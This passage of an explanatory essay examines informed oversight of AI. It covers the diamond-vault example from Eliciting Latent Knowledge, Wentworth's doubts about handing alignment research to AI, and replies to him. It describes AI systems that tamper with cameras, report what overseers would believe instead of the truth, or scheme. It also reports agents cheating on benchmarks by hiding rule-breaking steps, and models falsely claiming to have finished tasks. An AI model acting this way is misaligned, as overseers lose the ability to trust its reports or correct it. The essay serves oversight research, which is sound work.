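The uncle could use the same idea to test a reviewer. He could pay a programmer to put five security faults into a copy of the app, then ask the reviewer to look for faults without saying how many there were. If the reviewer found only one, the uncle would know not to rely on a clean report from that reviewer. Finding all five would be encouraging, but deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Members of Leike's audience raised the related problem that an evaluator might notice signs of tampering without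 understanding the flaw.

Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. But he adds that expressing preferences is very hard when the task is complex and people need to understand what is going on.

His method could perhaps test that part too. Researchers could delete a requirement from a good specification, rather than plant a fault in a finished app, and see whether the client notices. The uncle would read a specification that allows only one tank per customer, first alone and then with an adviser who knows about software but not about the Hendersons. If he caught the omission more often with the adviser, the conversation would have helped him work out what to ask for, as well as whether to believe an answer.

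## What this implies for overseeing AI that knows more than its overseer

When the uncle overlooks a fault in his app, he harms his own business. If a company trains an AI system on his ratings, the faults he overlooks also affect the apps that the system builds for everyone else. He is then an overseer, a person or process that judges an AI system's work to train, correct or approve it. Overseers are in the client's position whenever the system has information that would change their judgement.

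### Copied paintings and a particle accelerator

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Wentworth about air conditioners, called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. In one of his examples, people train an AI system to produce original art. An overseer who sees only the finished picture may not be able to tell whether it is original, because that depends on which other pictures the system drew on. The overseer can check this if the system looks up pictures in a stored collection, but if it memorised them during training, there is no list to check, and Christiano thought overseers would need new techniques.

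Suppose, with invented scores, an original picture earns 6 points on average, because some turn out badly, while a copy of a good but obscure painting earns 9. An overseer who doesn't recognise the copies will train the system to plagiarise, even though a copy is worth nothing to her.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the general case with two quantities, the value *U*(*y*) that an output *y* has for the overseer and the reward *B*(*y*) that she gives it. Aiming for a high reward amounts to aiming for a high value only if the system can't predict where the two will differ. A system that has copied a painting can predict this very well. The overseer may have this problem even if she is more intelligent than the system, because she can't work out from intelligence alone which paintings it has seen.

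An overseer could refuse to reward anything she doesn't fully understand, but she would then lose useful ideas. Christiano imagines an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or they can reject it and, by the same rule, every other useful idea they can't understand. He expects competition to make refusal harder, since people who move slowly may lose out to those who don't.

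Approving the design and waiting for results is reasonable if a bad result would be obvious and bearable. An accelerator that doesn't work would probably be both. But Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people might find it hard to take work back from AI systems after handing over a lot of it. They might have no other way to do it nearly as efficiently, and might be unsure whether anything had gone wrong.

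### A diamond in a vault

One response is to ask the system what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, worked out how this could go wrong, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they judge by the video.

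A video of a diamond sitting safely on its stand might mean that the security system stopped a thief, or that it tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools all of them. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

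A system that correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show must somehow represent the doctoring. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part of the system that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, so they have to hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

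Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator translates the system's information into human terms. For example, the system might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these descriptions fits. A human simulator reports what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

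In simple cases, both reporters give the same answers, so their training scores are identical. In a hard case, where the thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. Mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator a higher score. If people label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

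The same thing could happen in any conversation with an AI system. If the uncle asks whether strangers can read his customer records, a human simulator will give the answer he would have reached by looking at the app himself, and he would mistake it for a second opinion.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works in every case they could think of, so the human simulator shows that the simple method might fail, but not how often it would. In 2021 they hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand why the problem was hard. In the later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center uses the same vault example and is still looking for a way to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

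### Wentworth's argument

The owner of the diamond at least knows what to ask. Wentworth expects that people who hand alignment research over to AI systems won't even know that much. His argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* has three main premises:

1. The client does not know what to ask for.
2. The client can't reliably tell an expert's work from a non-expert's.
3. The client often doesn't notice when the work fails.

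He concludes that delegating alignment research will go badly by default, and that cleverer ways of producing the research help little. Developers might train a model further on alignment papers or have several copies of it discuss the problem, but these methods are meant to make the AI a better expert, and the client would understand no more than before.

With AI, the second premise is about training and prompting rather than hiring. A language model can write like an expert or like someone who only sounds like one. If the people who rate its alignment research can't tell the two apart, their ratings can't reliably teach it to reason like the expert. Wentworth compares one mistake of this kind to trusting a label. Someone decides that an AI system is safe because an entry called "will_kill_humans" in its model of the world is set to 99% false, even though the entry may not mean what its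 name suggests.

The argument depends most on the third premise. A client who noticed each failure could try another question or another expert and gradually learn what to ask for, but a client who notices nothing will not improve the result by repeating the process.

Wentworth recommends that overseers become experts themselves, as far as they can. He thinks people who want AI to align systems much smarter than humans should study how to align such systems, including the hardest parts of the problem, rather than methods that most researchers expect to stop working as AI improves. He doubts that anyone will learn enough in time, since there are no such systems to practise on, but he expects even partial understanding to help more than almost any progress elsewhere.

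DirectedEvolution suggested a shortcut in which people who can't yet check whether an AI system is aligned may still be able to evaluate proposed methods for checking alignment. Wentworth replied by imagining that the client from the comedy sketch is told to learn some geometry before ordering more red lines. She decides instead to hire someone to learn it for her, and says she will check their plan for checking the lines. Wentworth thinks she should stop inventing such plans and draw some lines on paper.

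DirectedEvolution agreed that this would be silly in her case, because she could look at drawings, but pointed out that alignment research offers nothing so easy to look at. Some parts of the work might be easier to hand over. DirectedEvolution gave the vault problem to ChatGPT, which proposed several solutions and then several ways for a dishonest system to defeat them. DirectedEvolution acknowledged that none of the ideas was new, but alignment researchers could have judged them as they would ideas from people.

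### Four replies to Wentworth

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed Wentworth's post some years later and thought it was uncharitable to the plans it criticised. People who favour delegation rely on the principle that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Kosoy says a world in which this was mostly false would be peculiar, because somebody who had really solved the alignment problem would be no more able to convince other people than somebody with a wrong solution. She also suggests developers could reduce misunderstandings by training AI systems to explain their answers as usefully as possible.

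Kosoy cautions that developers would have to train the explanations on subjects where they can tell good ones from bad, and then use them on alignment research, where they can't. The reporter in the vault has to make the same jump from easy cases to hard ones. She also worries that a reckless company might ask its own AI system for an alignment plan, get an overconfident one, and carry it out. She thinks delegation could be somewhat useful to people who moved one step at a time, thought hard about each proposal, and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

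Kosoy's principle is a good answer to the second premise when the expert is honest. But it helps less with the first premise, since people can't judge an idea that nobody has thought to propose. It may also fail if the expert tries to deceive them. Another commenter, aysja, argued that a capable AI system could exploit anything about a solution that people can't measure or don't understand. Delegation would then be safe only with systems that are smart enough to solve new scientific problems but not to deceive people, and aysja wasn't sure that such systems exist.

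Holden Karnofsky correctly points out that non-experts often work productively with experts. He also argues that if today's alignment researchers could solve the alignment problem given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to solve it with the help of many AI systems of roughly human ability. He expects alignment researchers to be central to any attempt to automate their work, and thinks they should do the research themselves now, partly as preparation. This advice is very close to Wentworth's remedy.

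The client Karnofsky has in mind is more like a senior programmer with a large team than like the uncle. Jonathan Paulson similarly expected AI engineers to treat an AI system's ideas like a paper from another laboratory, which might be wrong or even malicious but could still be worth reading. Karnofsky mentions two ways his argument could fail. Future alignment research might require skills that today's researchers lack, so they couldn't assess it, and some work may not go much faster when more workers share it.

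Steven Byrnes objected that people too incompetent to recognise a good solution to the alignment problem would also fail at doing the research themselves, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. Wentworth answered that people who want to delegate the problem usually want to avoid thinking hard about it, so they understand it less well than people who have tried to solve it. In reply to DirectedEvolution, he added that people get better at judging solutions as they learn.

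Byrnes's objection also depends on errors being equally easy to find whoever makes them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers will find errors harder to catch in research done by AI. AI systems may make mistakes that people rarely make, and reviewers may not look for them. For example, an AI agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the system under test that it is being tested. Training on human approval also tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

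Suppose people write 100 papers, and reviewers catch errors in 15 and miss errors in 5 others. The reviewers accept 85 papers, of which 5, or about 6%, are wrong. Now suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, and the reviewers catch errors in only 2 but miss errors in 10 others. Fewer of the AI's papers contain errors, 12 rather than 20, but the reviewers accept 98 of them, and about 10% of those are wrong. These figures are invented, and a better system might make fewer errors of both kinds. They show only that Byrnes's objection doesn't settle the matter, because the same reviewers could be good enough for human research but not for AI research.

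Roger Dearnaley thought the comedy sketch was irrelevant because people know a great deal about what makes people happy. Researchers in medicine, economics, psychology and design all study this in some way, and an AI system could read all of their work. He suggested that developers could start with something simpler, such as training a system to keep laboratory rats healthy, then move on to zoo animals and finally to people.

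This helps with what people value, which makes up a large part of the uncle's tacit requirements. An assistant that has read about small businesses should know, without asking, that he doesn't want strangers to have the code for a customer's gate. But the owner of the diamond already knows she wants it to stay in the vault, and her difficulty is finding out whether it has. Dearnaley agrees that people know less about how to make an AI system care about human happiness than about happiness itself. He thinks people will have to keep up with what AI systems discover in order to keep talking with those systems.

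### Whether checking is easier than producing

Kosoy's principle is one version of a common claim that checking a solution is easier than producing it. Wentworth thinks this intuition comes from computational complexity, where researchers often study a class of problems called NP. Checking looks easy there because a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

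One commenter answered that clients don't have to accept whatever they receive. If a client asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets will, he can send it back and ask for a simpler one. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A client would need very precise instruments to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but he can ask for a taller pile instead.

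Clients can also ask for evidence along with the work. Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to make a number by multiplying two primes, but hard to tell whether somebody else's number was made that way. Someone who sees only 3,599 has to search for its factors, 59 and 61, and for a number hundreds of digits long, that search could be impractical. If the person who made the number also hands over the factors, checking it takes very little work. Delegation is much safer when clients can get this kind of evidence, but nobody has found anything comparable for the claim that an AI system will behave well in situations that people can't test.

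Wentworth replied that the real difficulty is someone who wants to deceive the client. A dishonest programmer can put all his effort into hiding one fault, while the client has to search everywhere. The commenter with the pile of sand thought AI systems could do the searching, since it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. The commenter asked Wentworth for an example of a hole that would be hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

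Wentworth said people mostly wouldn't notice such cases even if they were common. He also mentioned juries, which he thinks are unreliable even though opposing lawyers point out each other's errors. Someone else objected that juries could be unreliable for other reasons.

In the same discussion, another commenter noticed that confirming a particular fault is different from confirming that there are none. Even if the uncle fixes every fault that an AI reviewer reports, he still has to decide whether to trust the reviewer when it reports nothing more. A reviewer with an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten faults will find all ten only about 35% of the time.

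People also disagree about what Christiano's side is claiming. One critic complained that Wentworth keeps attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the actual claim is that checking is easier than producing. The critic didn't much care whether his refrigerator had unnoticed faults, unless Wentworth also thought that building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

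Checking work can be easier than producing it and still be beyond a non-expert. Suppose a secure app takes 200 hours to write and 50 hours to check. A client who can check code saves 150 hours by delegating the writing. But a client with no security expertise can't do even one hour of the checking, so it doesn't help him that checking is faster than writing.

Wentworth said he doesn't need to show that most things are hard to check. If people's survival depends on an AI system having some property, and they can't tell whether it does, that is enough to stop them from delegating the system's alignment. Both sides could be right, because checking may be easier than producing for nearly everything people delegate, while something essential remains too hard for them to check.

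### Research with and without a clear test

Leike maintains that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to check than to produce. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that checking it is easy enough. They use Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without a definition of what a bus looks like. The worrying cases are fuzzy tasks in which human judgement is systematically wrong.

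Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about a plan, partly inspired by proposals from Leike, Joe Carlsmith and others, in which each generation of AI agents helps decide whether the next one is safe. People and agents together estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even assuming the current agents aren't scheming.

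Several reassuring results about an AI's safety may depend on the same mistake. Suppose overseers start out thinking a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then run five tests, each of which gives a result that is four times as likely if the system is safe. If the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all five rely on one shared assumption and would succeed or fail together, they count as only one test, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. Overseers who treated these tests as independent would be far too confident, even if each result were accurate.

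In most sciences, later work corrects errors like this. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and predict how well this training will carry over to tasks that they can't. Or they could improve scalable oversight, which means methods that let overseers judge work beyond their unaided ability. Debate is one such method, and Geoffrey Irving, who helped to propose it, co-wrote the paper. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to combine evidence that shares the same weaknesses.

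*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how much AI systems can do when people have already decided what to measure. In the experiment, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each problem at once for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results.

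For each behaviour, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. They measured success on each as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has achieved half of the possible improvement (0.3/0.6). The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. If a method achieved 0.8 on two benchmarks and zero on a third, its ordinary average would be 0.53 but its geometric mean would be zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

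On all ten problems, the agents' leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark they had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result didn't carry over, so the people who chose several different benchmarks contributed a lot to the success.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, perhaps because it is so hard for a first attempt to score well on the geometric mean. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as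 a direct comparison either. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues think this suggests that the agents may not need guidance from experienced people. That may be true of choosing a method, but people had already written the specification by choosing the problem, the benchmarks and the rules. In Wentworth's terms, those choices removed most of the client's ignorance before the experiment began. The researchers say they picked the task partly because benchmarks can show whether a method works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks where only human judgement can show this.

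Even with clear measurements, the researchers had to watch for cheating. They detected it in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some concealed steps that broke the rules. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had to approve the agents' code before it ran, so it might have shared some of their blind spots. These figures don't show how much cheating went undetected.

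Harder tasks seem to make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. An overseer who doesn't know that the task is impossible could easily believe such a claim and be pleased with the result.

### Where the comparison with a programmer fails

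The uncle has several advantages that overseers of AI may lack. He and his programmer have both lived among people, so they share a lot of knowledge that neither has to state. Language models have learned much of this from text, but the misnamed test file shows that they can still miss what would be obvious to a person. The uncle can also sue a programmer who leaves his records open, or at least refuse to recommend him. An AI system has no savings or career to lose. The company that sells it may lose money and its reputation, but only if somebody discovers the fault and can show who was responsible.

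He can also get a second opinion from a programmer with different teachers and habits. An overseer who asks another copy of the same model may get the same mistake again, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If his app turns out to be useless, he still has the cards in his drawer. People who came to depend on an AI system for most of their research might have nothing to go back to.

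In other ways, the overseer is better off. A programmer would lose patience if the uncle asked him to explain servers for the fifteenth time, but a language model won't. A model's training also covers many fields, so one with a little knowledge of both septic waste and software might recognize why the drivers' pink slips matter, if somebody mentions them.

The overseer can also question an AI system in ways she couldn't question a person. She can ask the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, change one detail at a time, and compare the answers. She can also put the system in an invented situation and watch what it does. A programmer would remember the earlier questions and try to stay consistent, and would probably notice he was being tested. AI systems sometimes notice this too, which makes invented situations less reliable.

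Repeating a question is a good way to expose careless or made-up answers, because these tend to vary, but it doesn't expose an error that the system makes every time. A human simulator would pass such a test easily, since it would consistently say that the diamond was still in the vault.

### What an overseer would need for each kind of requirement

Overseers can do better by learning more, as Wentworth recommends, but what they need also depends on which kind of requirement is missing from the specification. The table covers the four kinds.

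| What is missing | Whether conversation reveals it | What an overseer of AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit requirement | Often, if the expert asks about exceptions and the client can correct a restatement | A system that asks early, and restates the task in terms that the overseer can correct |
| Unformed preference | Partly, because a question can raise the choice but people may need to see the options before they can settle it | Several quite different options to try, and time to change her mind |
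| Unknown consequence | Yes, if each side mentions the facts that the other lacks and the client follows the explanation | Answers based on what the system knows rather than on what she would believe, and enough background to follow them |
| Hidden fault | Seldom, because the client may not know to ask and can't tell whether the answer is true | Evidence that she can check herself, reviewers that don't share the system's blind spots, and a way to recover if they miss something |
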